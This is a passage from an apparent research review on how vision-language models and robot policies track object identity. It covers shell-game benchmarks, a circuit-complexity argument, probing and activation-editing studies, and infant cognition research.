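A model can fail a shell game because it misperceives a swap or because it doesn't combine the swaps correctly. Cohen and Mooney (2026), in *MET-Bench*, tried to separate the two by making the swaps easy to recognise. Their shell game has ten swaps, and each is either a short text such as "1 swap 2" or a still image that depicts the exchange. All six models in one comparison identified the swap in every image. The table shows how well three of them tracked the ball when they reasoned step by step:

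| Accuracy (%) | Swaps as text | Swaps as images | Images first translated into text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2 | 36.6 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100 | 38.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.8 | 32.4 | 91.8 |

Cohen and Mooney conclude that the models' main weakness is reasoning over images rather than perceiving them. That may be too strong, because they measured perception with a separate task of naming the swap. A model that can name a swap may still misread some images when it has to follow a ball through ten of them. Without step-by-step reasoning, models scored at chance even when the swaps were given as text, so part of the problem is not visual. Stronger reasoning models have closed the gap on this test, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 100% with images and GPT-5.2 scoring 99%.

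Learning to combine swaps in one format also doesn't carry over to the other. Reinforcement learning on text games raised Gemma 3 4B from 37.6% to 92.2% on text but left it at chance on images. Training on images raised its image score to 90.4% but barely raised its text score.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, reach nearly the opposite diagnosis. They transcribed the events in several simple video tasks by hand. Models solved these tasks almost perfectly from the transcript but did badly from the video, which suggests that they failed to perceive the events. Slowing the videos down, so that each event covered more frames, helped only slightly. The researchers also found errors in the models' reasoning when recognising an event, linking an object to its earlier appearances, and updating the state after an event.

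The two diagnoses are compatible because the studies used different materials. Cohen and Mooney designed their images so that a model could recognise each swap from one picture, whereas in a real shuffle a model has to infer the swap from motion across frames. On VET-Bench, Gemini-3-Pro misidentified swaps but correctly updated the objects' positions based on them, which looks like the failure that Yu and colleagues describe.

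### A limit on fixed-depth models

Liu and Lee also proved a theorem about how hard this kind of tracking is. It concerns circuits, which are networks of simple logical units. A circuit's depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, even when many units work in parallel. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve at a depth that doesn't grow with the input's length, using units that can check whether enough of their inputs are on. In NC¹, each unit takes only a couple of inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. A problem is NC¹-complete if it belongs to NC¹ and is at least as hard as every other problem there.

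The theorem is that tracking five or more identical objects is NC¹-complete. Here, tracking means deciding whether every object ends up where it started, given a video that shows the objects' positions and satisfies the continuity condition.

One half of the proof shows that NC¹ is enough. A small circuit can match the objects in each pair of neighbouring frames, which gives one permutation per pair. Other circuits then combine the permutations two at a time. Eight permutations become four, then two, then one, so doubling the length of the video adds only one round of combining.

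The other half shows that the problem is as hard as anything in NC¹. It starts from a puzzle that David Barrington proved NC¹-complete in 1989, which is to decide whether a list of swaps between neighbouring items in a row of five returns every item to where it began. Liu and Lee turn each swap into a short clip in which one object passes above the other, so anything that can track the objects in the resulting video can solve the puzzle.

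Earlier work showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can. If TC⁰ is strictly smaller than NC¹, no such transformer can track five identical objects through videos of every length and give the answer directly. That TC⁰ is strictly smaller is still an assumption. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also relies on a separation between constant-depth and deeper circuits, which it describes as widely believed but unproven.

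Writing out intermediate steps lifts the restriction, because the model can use each step as input to the next. But a model that can express a solution won't necessarily learn it in training. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions about the text and the position codes, transformers that write out their reasoning can't learn a problem outside TC⁰ in a way that carries over to inputs of any length.

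The theorem requires at least five objects and covers videos of unlimited length, so it doesn't explain why models fail with three cups and a single swap. Permutations of fewer than five objects have a simpler structure that may allow shortcuts, and the two-cup problem is known to be in TC⁰. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an ordinary VLM solving VET-Bench with a direct answer.

Liu and Lee trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 500 shell games, using only the final answers, and its error stayed at chance level after 60 passes through the data. They took this as evidence that direct answers fail in practice as well as in theory. But the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B in the table above solves every game in VET-Bench with a single answer token. Ye and colleagues had trained it to name the ball's position throughout the video as well as at the end. The models and the amount of data also differ, so the comparison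 isn't clean, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B's failure seems to be a problem of learning rather than capacity.

### Writing the path down

Liu and Lee's own remedy was to fine-tune Molmo2, an open VLM, to write out the object's coordinates over time before answering. Molmo2 could already list an object's coordinates every half second when asked to track it, but when asked where the queen was at the end, it guessed instead of using this ability. If the last horizontal coordinate is 247 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the answer is "left".

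The training used only 300 text examples with made-up paths, and no video. It took about three minutes on one graphics processor and raised accuracy on VET-Bench from near chance to 91%. So Molmo2 could already follow identical objects and only needed to learn to use this ability to answer questions. Most of its remaining errors appear as sudden jumps in the path, where it switched to another cup.

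Yang and colleagues found that the same model's accuracy fell back to 32.7% on the real cup games. Hands and clutter may confuse the model, but it may also lose points because the correct answers count from the left of the person moving the cups, who faces the camera in most of the videos. A model that follows the right cup but reports its position from the camera's side would often be marked wrong. The method also fails on games shown as still images (33%), where there is no continuous path to write down.

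### Handing identity to a tracker

Yang and colleagues leave the VLM unchanged and have a separate program, SAM 2.1, follow the objects. Their system, called Track, Then Bind, works as follows:

1. The VLM reads the question and lists the objects that matter, such as the ball and the cups.
2. It draws boxes around them in a few frames, and the tracker follows each one through the video under its own number.
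3. The system looks for the moment at which the target can be identified. For a card, this is while it is face up. For a ball, it is just as a cup covers it.
4. The VLM sees a short clip around that moment with the numbers drawn on it, and says which number has the target. If the system found no such moment, the clip is the whole video.
5. The system describes the tracks' final order in words, and the VLM answers from this description without seeing the video again.

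With Qwen3-VL, this solves all of VET-Bench. On the real cup games it raises the 32-billion-parameter version from 35.5% to 52.3%. Changing one step at a time shows which of them matter:

| Accuracy (%) | Shell, 8B | Card, 8B | Real, 8B | Shell, 32B | Card, 32B | Real, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100 | 100 | 51.4 | 100 | 100 | 52.3 |
| Numbers drawn on the video, original question asked | 44.0 | 40.0 | 32.7 | 78.0 | 100 | 40.2 |
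| VLM asked where the target is at the end | 28.0 | 36.0 | 38.3 | 46.0 | 88.0 | 49.5 |
| Same description, but with the video shown again | 38.0 | 72.0 | 46.7 | 76.0 | 96.0 | 48.6 |

The last row is the most surprising. The VLM has a correct description of where the tracked cup ended up, and all that changes is that it also sees the shuffle. For the smaller model, accuracy on the shell game falls from 100% to 38%. It evidently trusts its own reading of the video over the text. (On the real games the loss is only four or five videos out of 107, so it could be chance.)

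Yang and colleagues inspected 38 errors by the smaller model on real cup games that came from identifying or tracking the cups. The target's number never moved to another cup. Either the VLM had picked the wrong cup at the start, or the tracker had lost one of the other cups, which made the count from the left wrong.

A model that can already follow the cups does worse with the added system. GPT-6.1's score on the real games falls from 92.5% to 71.0% when it uses the system. The tracker's numbers are indices, but they are outside the VLM, so the tracker's success is not evidence that the VLM has indices of its own.

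### Attention heads that combine frames

To follow a cup without outside help, a VLM must use attention to combine information from different frames. *Map the Flow* (2025) tested where this happens by blocking attention between frames. In a model fine-tuned on video, blocking it in the early to middle layers badly hurt performance, and the model sometimes reported the opposite direction of motion. A version without video training was mostly unaffected, so the dependence evidently came from the video training. *Causality Matters* (2025) finds that a video model gets its information about order more from the restriction that each token can attend only to earlier ones than from explicit position codes.

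Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCUITPROBE*, looked for individual heads that do this work. They first kept the heads that direct enough of their attention to the video. For each one they computed p_t, the share of its video attention that goes to frame t, and then the effective number of frames it uses:

n_eff = 1 / Σ_t p_t².

A head that attends to one frame has an n_eff of 1, and one that divides its attention equally among four frames has an n_eff of 4. A head counts as a "temporal head" if its n_eff is high enough and the frames it attends to are spread widely over the video.

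Amplifying the output of these heads in layers 20 to 25 of Qwen2.5-VL raised its score on TempCompass, a test of temporal understanding, from 73.6% to 76.0%. This was the largest gain among six ranges of layers, but it shrank to 0.8 points when the model was given twice as many frames. A model trained only on images gained at most 0.2 points and usually got worse. The heads seem to help the model answer questions about time, but the evidence is weak.

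The same study suggests that the models mostly accumulate information from individual frames without representing the changes between states. In a clip of a person standing up, the words the researchers decoded from a fixed patch still related to sitting after the movement began, and only gradually changed to words for standing.

None of this work used identical objects. A head with a high n_eff could be collecting evidence that a cup appears in many frames without linking any cup to the same cup in an earlier frame. Assouel and colleagues have identified heads that use an object's position as an index, but only in still images.

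### Inside a model that succeeds

Ye and colleagues have looked inside a VLM that wins shell games. RecurrentVLM is a version of Qwen3.5-4B with one change to its eight attention layers. An ordinary layer computes the keys and values of earlier tokens from its own input, x. To update the ball's position after a swap, the model has to use the previous result, which is available only in a higher layer. RecurrentVLM instead computes the keys and values of earlier frames from the layer's output, z:

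k̃ = W_K z, ṽ = W_V z.

(The layer normalises z first.) The layer can now combine its last result with the new frames and use the outcome at the next step. Each step covers two frames, or a quarter of a second of video. In training, the model has to output the ball's position after every step.

In the fine-tuned model without recurrence, the first layer from which a linear probe could read the ball's position came about one attention layer later for every two swaps, so no layers were left after about ten swaps. Ye and colleagues think this is why VLMs fail at long games. But if each layer combined results in pairs, as in Liu and Lee's proof, eight layers could in principle handle 256 swaps, so the limit of ten reflects the method this model happened to learn.

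In RecurrentVLM, a probe could read the position after the fourth attention layer at every point in games of 100 swaps, with about 95% accuracy on average. Inside that layer the update happens in stages. The table gives probe accuracy at three points, where chance is 33%:

| Point in the fourth attention layer | Current swap | Ball's last position | Ball's new position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 100 | 37 | 38 |
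| After attention | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| After the feed-forward step | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Attention retrieves the object's last position. Ye and colleagues say the feed-forward step then calculates the new one, although a probe could already read the new position with 95% accuracy before that step. The two steps' roles are clearer midway through training, when probe accuracy for the new position was 63% after attention and 80% after the feed-forward step.

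Interventions confirm that the model uses this state. Six of the layer's 16 heads are critical, and switching off any one of them lowers accuracy on 50-swap games from 99% to between 28% and 57%. The researchers also copied the stored keys and values from the middle of game B into game A, and the model's later answers followed game B in 98% of cases. Copying only the most recent step was enough in 83%. The ball had been out of sight long before the copy, so the model carries a state forward and bases its answers on it.

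This state could be an index or a trace whose position the model keeps updating. The probes read the ball's current place, which was also the training target. Versions trained with up to three balls and five cups scored 87% to 100% after 50 swaps, so the model can tell several objects apart. To show that the state is an index, researchers would need to show that other features, such as each ball's colour, are attached to it and move with it.

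The probes also used games in which still images mark each swap, so they examine how the model updates a position, not how it follows motion. RecurrentVLM can do both, since it scored 91% on videos with 16 swaps, but nobody has yet traced how it recognises a swap from the cups' motion. Nobody outside OpenAI can probe GPT-6.1 this way, because its interface returns text and not activations.

Keeping an up-to-date state can make a model worse at recalling earlier events. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with and without recurrence on the Perception Test's general questions. The recurrent version was 5.8 points better on one type of question about the state after an action, but 7.7 points worse at recalling the order of events, because it had replaced details of earlier moments with the latest state.

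## What category labels add to identity

Representing an object's category doesn't help a model tell the cups in a shell game apart, because they all belong to the same category. It is more useful in most scenes. If a mug and a bowl go under a cloth and a hand later pulls out the mug, a model that has kept only the categories "mug" and "bowl" can still tell which of the two has come back.

### Kinds and the changes an object can survive

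Whether something remains the same object after a change seems to depend on what kind of object it is. A mug survives a chipped handle but not being ground to powder, even though all of its material is still on the table. A lump of clay squashed into a disc is still the same lump. An observer who sees an object before and after a change therefore has to know its kind to judge whether it still exists.

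Concepts that provide criteria for whether something is the same object are called sortals. Xu and Carey (1996) describe two levels of sortals in *Infants’ Metaphysics*. The most general is "bounded physical object", whose criteria of identity concern only space and time. More specific sortals, such as "dog" or "car", add further criteria.

A category label can also stay the same when an object's appearance changes too much for feature comparison to work. A mug looks like a circle from above and a rectangle with a loop from the side, and a white mug looks orange by lamplight. Features stored from one view may match another view poorly, while the label "mug" still applies to both.

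### Infants and kinds

The best-known human evidence for this view comes from infants. Even very young infants use the paths objects take to work out how many there are. Wagner and Carey (2003) explain that if objects come out one at a time from the outer sides of two screens, and nothing ever crosses the gap between the screens, infants treat them as two objects. With a single wide screen, the paths are consistent with either one object or two. When Xu and Carey used this arrangement with two objects of different kinds, 12-month-olds concluded that there were two.

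Younger infants seem unable to use kinds in this way. *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation* describes a test with a cup sitting on a shoe. Ten-month-olds treated the pair as two objects only after seeing the cup move separately from the shoe, while twelve-month-olds and adults didn't need to see the movement. Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world*, proposes that young infants have the concept of a physical object but may lack concepts like "cup" and "bottle" until about 11 months.

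The change comes at about the age children start to learn words. Researchers still disagree about whether the words cause it, according to a review in *Individuation in Neural Models with and without Visual Grounding* (Tikhonov, Bylinina and Yamshchikov, 2024).

Other results fit this account less well. In *Object individuation*, Wilcox (1999) changed one feature at a time between an object's disappearance and its return. Infants used shape and size to tell objects apart at 4.5 months, pattern at 7.5 months and colour at 11.5 months. So some differences in appearance matter long before infants are supposed to have concepts of specific kinds. *Why Not Just Features?* argues that infants learn how features usually change in familiar events and can pass these tests without representing individual objects. The same doubt applies to a model whose measured surprise rises when a duck goes behind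 a screen and a ball comes out, because it may only have learned that this sequence is rare.

### Motion against surface features in adults

In adults, motion and place can override surface features. In the letter-naming task described earlier, viewers name a letter fastest when it returns in its original shape. Pirkner and Kimchi (2011) report that this advantage appeared consistently when a continuous path linked the old and new positions, but did not appear when only surface features, such as colour, linked them.

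Features still matter. *Features, as well as space and time, guide object persistence* (2010) found that an abrupt change of features can disrupt the advantage even when the path is continuous. Hollingworth and Franconeri reject the claim that path dominates. In *Object correspondence across brief occlusion*, they found that viewers relied on both path and surface features when an object was briefly hidden.

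These experiments compare an index with a stored trace. They provide little evidence about category codes, because a red disc that turns green is still a disc. The earlier finding is more relevant because it involves a change of kind. Viewers may see a single object go behind a screen and come out as a different kind of thing, so such a change doesn't always break identity, at least in perception.

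### Why a shared code cannot pick out one mug

The case against category codes is short. Let c(x) be the code a model stores for object x. If a and b are both mugs, then c(a) = c(b), and for any later computation g,

g(c(a)) = g(c(b)).

Any computation the rest of the network performs on the code gives the same result for both mugs. Different categories are good evidence that two sightings are of different objects, but matching categories show only that the sightings could be of the same object.

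How much a category code helps depends on which other objects are present. Suppose a kitchen contains twelve objects, three of them mugs, and a model has to identify the one it saw before. If all twelve are equally likely, it needs log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of information. The code "mug" narrows the candidates to three, supplying two bits. The model has to get the other 1.6 bits from something else, such as the object's path or a chip in its rim. In a cupboard containing only twelve mugs, the code supplies no information. A finer label, like "blue mug with a chipped rim", supplies more, but it is close to being a stored trace and still can't distinguish the mug from an exact copy.

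Category codes can still narrow the candidates, and a model can use them to re-identify objects of different kinds after a gap that breaks every object's path. It can also use them to determine which changes to allow for, so that it matches a flattened lump of clay to the earlier lump but doesn't match a plate to the mug.

### Finding words in the image tokens

A VLM can do any of this only if it represents kinds of objects. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Neo, Ong and colleagues looked for such representations with the "logit lens", which applies a language model's final word-predicting step to activations from earlier layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the representations of image tokens seemed to become more like those of words as they passed through the layers. At the best layer for each image, around layer 26 of 33 on average, 23.7% of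 the tokens on an object decoded to its name. For Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was 6.5%. Some tokens decoded to finer details, such as the diamond pattern on a sweater.

Much of this apparent drift may come from the logit lens, which compares every layer with the model's output vocabulary, a comparison that suits the last layers best. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compares image tokens with the activations of words in real sentences, taken from several layers. Across 15 VLMs, 68% of image tokens were interpretable this way, against 24% with the logit lens. Most tokens were interpretable from the first layers onward, and they changed little between layers.

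Krojer and colleagues use a generous standard. They count a token as interpretable if GPT-5 judges that at least one of its five closest words relates to the patch or to something elsewhere in the image. They also didn't test whether these interpretations affect the model's answers.

In other studies, too, the result depended on how the model was examined. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that late image tokens decoded to commas and articles, but once a component common to text in general was removed, they decoded to words like "bench" and "refrigerator". In examples from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens on a hat and a bowl decoded to the right word in the earliest layers, while those on a plate did so only from the middle layers onward. VLMs evidently represent an object's category, but the category label would not distinguish two mugs in one image, because both would decode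 to "mug".

### What a model infers from one object

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, tested how closely different levels of category depend on each other. They cut single objects out of photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts, and put them on a grey background. Two VLMs then had to choose the kind of scene, say whether it was indoors or outdoors, and name the object. (The study calls this last task "object identity", but it concerns only the object's kind.)

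| Correct answers (%) | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Scene, from the whole photograph | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| Scene, from the object alone | 58.6 | 53.4 |
| … when the model named the object correctly | 65.6 | 60.4 |
| … when it named the object wrongly | 41.8 | 31.0 |
| Indoors or outdoors, from the object alone | 93.8 | 85.0 |
| … when the model named the object correctly | 96.0 | 90.6 |
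| … when it named the object wrongly | 88.7 | 67.1 |

Chance is 12.5% for the scene and 50% for indoors or outdoors. A model that gets the object's name wrong can thus still do much better than chance on the scene, even though each wrong name on offer was an object typical of one of the other scenes. The object LLaVA named could plausibly appear in the scene it chose in only 62% of cases, compared with 84% for InternVL.

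The activations also differed between scene names and indoor/outdoor labels. From the first layer onward, the more strongly the image tokens indicated the correct scene name, the more likely the model was to choose it. For indoor/outdoor labels, this link appeared only in later layers of InternVL and only in the last few layers of LLaVA. So a model probably doesn't derive everything else it outputs about an object from a single category code.

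Vilas and colleagues also measured how much an object's representation depends on its surroundings. For each object, they averaged the cosine similarity between its tokens in the full photograph and the same tokens on grey:

S = (1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} cos(h_p^full, h_p^alone),

where P is the set of patches that lie entirely on the object. The average was 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL. Objects with more stable representations got more correct answers in all three tasks, even after allowing for their size. An increase of one standard deviation in stability roughly doubled the odds of naming the object correctly in LLaVA, and multiplied them by about 2.5 in InternVL.

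This matters for tracking because an object's background changes whenever the object moves. If the object's tokens change too, they match a stored trace less well. But the result is a correlation, and objects that are easy to recognise may have more stable representations. Replacing a whole kitchen with grey is also a more drastic change than moving a mug from the table to a shelf. The study did not test whether stability helps a model recognise the same individual object.

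### A mark for the object in question

A VLM can also mark an object as the one a question is about. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question before the image so that the image tokens could use information from it. Each synthetic image showed three objects. The questions were about how many shapes were red, whether there was a circle, or which shape was to the left of another.

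A linear probe could predict from an object's tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the question was about that object. Its accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. Accuracy stayed at chance in every layer when there was no text before the image, or when that text described all the objects without asking anything or described objects that weren't in the image.

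To extract the signal, Song and colleagues then ran the model twice on the same image with different questions, so that an object was relevant in one run and irrelevant in the other. They averaged the difference between the object's activations in the two runs over many images to get a "reference" vector. Suppose an image shows a green circle with a red circle to its left and a blue triangle to its right, and the question is about the shape on the left. They found that subtracting the vector from the red circle's activations and adding it to the triangle's makes the model describe the triangle instead.

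Such edits changed about 60% of initially correct answers in the counting task and nearly all in the other two. Random vectors of the same length were less effective. Vectors from one task mostly worked in the others, although the spatial task's vector transferred poorly to counting. Vectors from the synthetic images also worked on photographs.

This signal is much more like an index than a category code. A red heart's category code shouldn't depend on the question, so it should be the same in both runs, but the reference signal appears in only one. The same vector also works for hearts, triangles and objects in photographs, so it doesn't describe the object it marks.

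It is a limited index, however. Adding the vector to a second object could raise the model's count from one to two, so several objects can have the same mark, and the mark alone can't distinguish them. The model also places the mark by matching a description. No two objects in the synthetic images shared a colour or a shape, and no photograph showed two objects of the same class, so it is unclear whether the model can mark just one of two identical mugs. The images were also still. A natural next test would be to ask the model about "the mug that starts on the left", have two identical mugs swap places, and check which one has the mark afterwards.

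Song and colleagues also found that, a few layers later, the colour and shape of the object in question became more pronounced in its tokens. When they froze those tokens so that later layers could not change them, the model became less confident in the correct answer. The model therefore seems to mark the object first and then strengthen the features it needs to report.

### Sameness through change

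If a model can infer from an object's kind which changes the object can survive, it should judge correctly what stays the same when the object's appearance changes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 VLMs on a simple form of this ability, such as recognising that a plate seen at an angle is still round, a white wall in shadow is still white, and a distant car is as big as a near one. The test had more than 230 items, mostly photographs or videos. Average accuracy was 72.3% for shape, 58.8% for colour and 58.4% for size.

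Accuracy rose by about 12 points with each tenfold increase in model size. The best models at the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, exceeded 90%, so the averages are a poor guide to current models. Sun and colleagues suggest that models can judge shape with simple geometric shortcuts. Models may also sometimes infer shape from the object's category. Plates are nearly always round, so a model that recognises a plate can answer "round", but it can't infer the plate's colour the same way.

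Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, rule out this kind of shortcut with matched controls. Their benchmark builds on Jean Piaget's conservation tasks for children. In 192 videos, a person spreads out a row of coins, moves a straw, reshapes playdough or pours liquid into a different glass, and the model has to say whether the number, length, size or volume is still the same. Another 192 videos show the same objects and setting, but the quantity changes. Six people answered 98.35% of a sample of the questions correctly. The 112 VLMs scored from about 20% to 69%, and chance is 33.3%.

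Models that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed (r = −0.51), which suggests that many of them answer "the same" by default. They gave this answer roughly 70% to 86% of the time when blank white images replaced the videos, but only about 60% of the time on real videos in which the quantity stayed the same. The real videos therefore made them less accurate in these cases.

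Luo and colleagues also counted how often a model got both a video and its matched control right. Of the 112 models, 82 did so less than 10% of the time, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more than 33.3% of the time. The researchers treat 33.3% as chance here too, but two independent guesses would both be right 11.1% of the time, so more than three models may have beaten chance. Newer models may also do better, as they do on shell games.

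The default answer is roughly what general knowledge about kinds would supply. A model can know without watching the video that pouring a liquid doesn't change its volume, but only the video shows whether somebody also added water. Extra frames did not reliably help, even for volume and size, where the model has to see the event to know the answer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrong "same" answers were associated with more attention to the first frame and less to later ones. This would be expected if the model kept a representation of the initial state without updating it, but the evidence comes from one model and no intervention has tested this explanation.

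The benchmark tests judgments about whether a quantity stays the same, not whether an object does. If somebody secretly replaced the playdough with an equal amount of identical playdough, the correct answer would still be "the same".

### When there is no name for it

The closest existing comparison between a label and a visual trace uses pairs of still images. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, marked a point, shape or face in one image and asked VLMs to find its match among four options in another. Some of the targets had familiar names and others did not. As a measure of the visual information available, they also compared the target's tokens directly with those of each option and chose the closest. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, where chance is 25%:

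| Target | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Direct comparison of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object part with a name (a bicycle's pedal) | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object part without one | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shape (a star) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Random squiggle | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrity's face | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Synthetic face | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The model was better at matching things it could name. Reasoning in words made it much worse at matching squiggles, apparently because it invented misleading descriptions. Comparing tokens was also less accurate for unnamed targets, so the lack of a name explains only part of the difference. Celebrity faces are a special case because each name refers to one person, whereas an ordinary mug has no name of its own.

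Shahgir and colleagues then taught smaller models arbitrary names for the squiggles, using tasks with only one image at a time. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy at matching squiggles between images rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with names like "cup" and "anchor", and to 62.8% with random strings of characters. Gemma 3 4B also improved, but random strings helped it more than ordinary words (65.1% against 50.5%).

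However, VLMs can learn to match shapes they have no names for. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-2B directly on 1,000 pairs of images with squiggles, it matched new squiggles of similar complexity with 98.7% accuracy. It also reached 90.5% on moderately complex mazes, which look nothing like squiggles. It had no names for these shapes, so it must have compared how they looked. Ordinary training, though, seems to favour matching by label.

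### Setting category against trace

This study varies whether a label is available, but it never tests cases where the label and the appearance support different answers. No published experiment seems to have done so for an object that disappears and returns.

Teaching a VLM arbitrary names would make it possible to test whether category labels affect how it tracks identity. An experimenter could draw three squiggles, A, B and C, with B about halfway between the other two in appearance, and train two copies of the same model. The first copy learns one name for A and B and another for C, while the second learns one name for B and C and another for A. Both copies then watch the same video, in which B goes behind a screen and A and C later come out from opposite sides. Each copy has to say whether A or C is the original object with a changed shape.

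If the models rely on the category code, the first copy should choose A and the second C, even though both have seen the same pixels. If they rely on a stored trace, both should make the same choice. Redrawing B to look gradually more like A would then show how much resemblance it takes to outweigh a shared name.

Name training might also make A and B look more alike to the first copy, and the trace account would then make the same prediction. To check for this, the experimenter would need to compare the tokens of the three shapes in each copy. A stronger test would edit the object's stored kind, as suggested earlier, by changing the name while B is behind the screen.

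Another version could cover the index account by removing the screen and letting B turn slowly into C in full view, with A nearby. A model that follows the object should choose C regardless of which names it has learned. If the first copy chose C even though the shared name favours A, that would show that continuity had overridden the category.

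## Object identity inside robot policies

A robot policy must turn its representation of a mug into a movement, so researchers can also watch where the robot's hand goes. But a policy trained on hundreds of demonstrations of the same reach may fetch the mug without keeping track of it, because the mug is always in the same place.

### Policies with and without a past

A policy that sees only the current frame can use past events only if their effects are visible in that frame. It can tell from a mug in the gripper that the robot has already picked the mug up, but it can't tell which of three identical cups has a ball under it. *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026) points out that developers usually build VLA policies around a fixed camera over a table, and so assume that the object named in the instruction is in view.

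MolmoBot, an open VLA policy, receives no record of its earlier actions, yet a probe can read from its activations whether it is reaching, grasping, carrying or placing. To test what this information depends on, *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* froze the arm for several actions. Freezing it during a reach shifted the decoded stage towards "grasp" and added 43 percentage points to the share of steps with a command to close the gripper. Freezing it during placing lowered that share by 68 points. The arm probably stops in demonstrations whenever the gripper opens or closes, so the policy treats a motionless arm as a sign that the next stage has begun.

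Other policies keep something from earlier frames. *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (2026) writes their general form as

A_t ~ π(· | o_t, m_t),

where o_t contains the current images, the robot's joint readings and the instruction, m_t is the stored history, and A_t is a short sequence of actions. The formula leaves open what m_t contains. In *ActMem* (2026) it includes tokens from past frames, which are stored traces. In one example, a robot had to put cookies in the top drawer and chocolate in another. After 61 seconds, as the policy predicted the step "close the middle drawer", it attended to a frame from 33 seconds that showed the relevant event, which was no longer visible.

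Policies with a memory can do well at a simple shell game. On the version in MIKASA-Robo, a simulated benchmark, *ActMem* and SimpleMemVLA both succeeded in around 95% of trials. CronusVLA, an earlier VLA policy, succeeded in 32%, about the same as guessing among three cups. But the cups in this version stay still, so the policy only has to remember a location. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) adds a version in which the cups swap positions for 20 to 35 simulation steps, or 100 to 400 in a longer variant, before the robot may touch one.

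Results on real robots also suggest that remembering a place is easier than following an object. In *MemoryVAM* (2026), a policy with a memory achieved 75% success on a real shell game. A policy without one collapsed on tasks where the current scene doesn't show what has already happened. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) combines a compressed summary of the past with retrieved images. This raised average success on four real tasks from 37.5% to 62.5%, mostly by helping the robot count repeated actions. The policy still failed when cups swapped places, and the paper describes persistent identity as an unsolved problem.

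### What probes find in a policy

Most probing studies use policies without an explicit memory, so they show what a policy represents about the current scene. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained linear probes on all 33 layers of OpenVLA's language model (including the input embeddings). They used ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark that most of the studies below also use. Each task involves two black bowls, and the instruction identifies one by its location, such as the bowl next to the ramekin. The probes predicted relations between objects, such as whether a bowl was on the plate, and action states, such as whether the robot was holding it. Accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers. The researchers had expected the relations to appear in earlier layers than the action states, but found no such order.

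These accuracies are hard to interpret. The researchers dropped only labels that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, and they didn't balance the rest. If a relation holds in 5% of frames, a probe that always predicts "false" is right 95% of the time. The test episodes also came from the same ten tasks as the training episodes, with almost the same layouts, so a probe could infer many of the relations by recognising the task and its current stage. The labels distinguish the two bowls, but the bowls are in different places, so a probe can tell them apart from a single frame.

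MolmoBot provides more precise evidence. Researchers moved the target object around work surfaces in simulated houses and trained linear probes to read its position from the policy's vision-language part. In houses held out of training, a three-dimensional subspace predicted the object's position with an R² of 0.75, and adding dimensions didn't help. For the robot's hand, R² was 0.92. Moving the object or the hand by a given distance and direction shifted the activations consistently, so each subspace roughly preserves the geometry of the workspace.

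The same policy represents its distance from the target with one code for 15 to 70 centimetres and another for less than 15. Erasing 32 directions of the long-range code reduced the R² of a probe for long-range distance from 0.84 to nearly zero, but a probe for short-range distance still reached 0.71.

The position probe reads out the location of the object named in the instruction, so the policy must have picked that object out. It may do this again in every frame by matching the name to what is visible. The experimenters also made the object jump between recordings, so the policy had no continuous path to follow. Pylyshyn's index would lose an object that jumped like this, but MolmoBot's position code evidently doesn't depend on tracking the object as it moves.

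Policies also represent what kind of thing an object is. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) probed seven VLA policies for twelve object properties, testing the probes on objects that were not in their training data. Probes on the tokens of an object's name beat chance by 41 points for category but by only 19 for mass and for fragility. Category had more room for improvement because its chance level was lower, but probes for price and typical loudness beat chance by about 30 points with the same chance level as mass. Robot training weakened most of these signals in the name tokens. Category information is thus readily available to a policy, but it can't be used to distinguish one mug from another.

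### From activations to movement

Editing a policy's activations can change what it represents about the current state, which the MolmoBot study calls belief, or what it commands, which the study calls action. The researchers searched for a change to a late layer that would reverse the gripper's open or close command without affecting the arm. Most of the changes they found lay along a single direction, which mainly affected the gripper but also moved the arm somewhat. As described earlier, editing the wrist angle made the policy compensate. When the researchers applied the edit at every step, the corrections added up, and the wrist turned away from the edited angle by 1.0 to 1.3 times the size of the edit.

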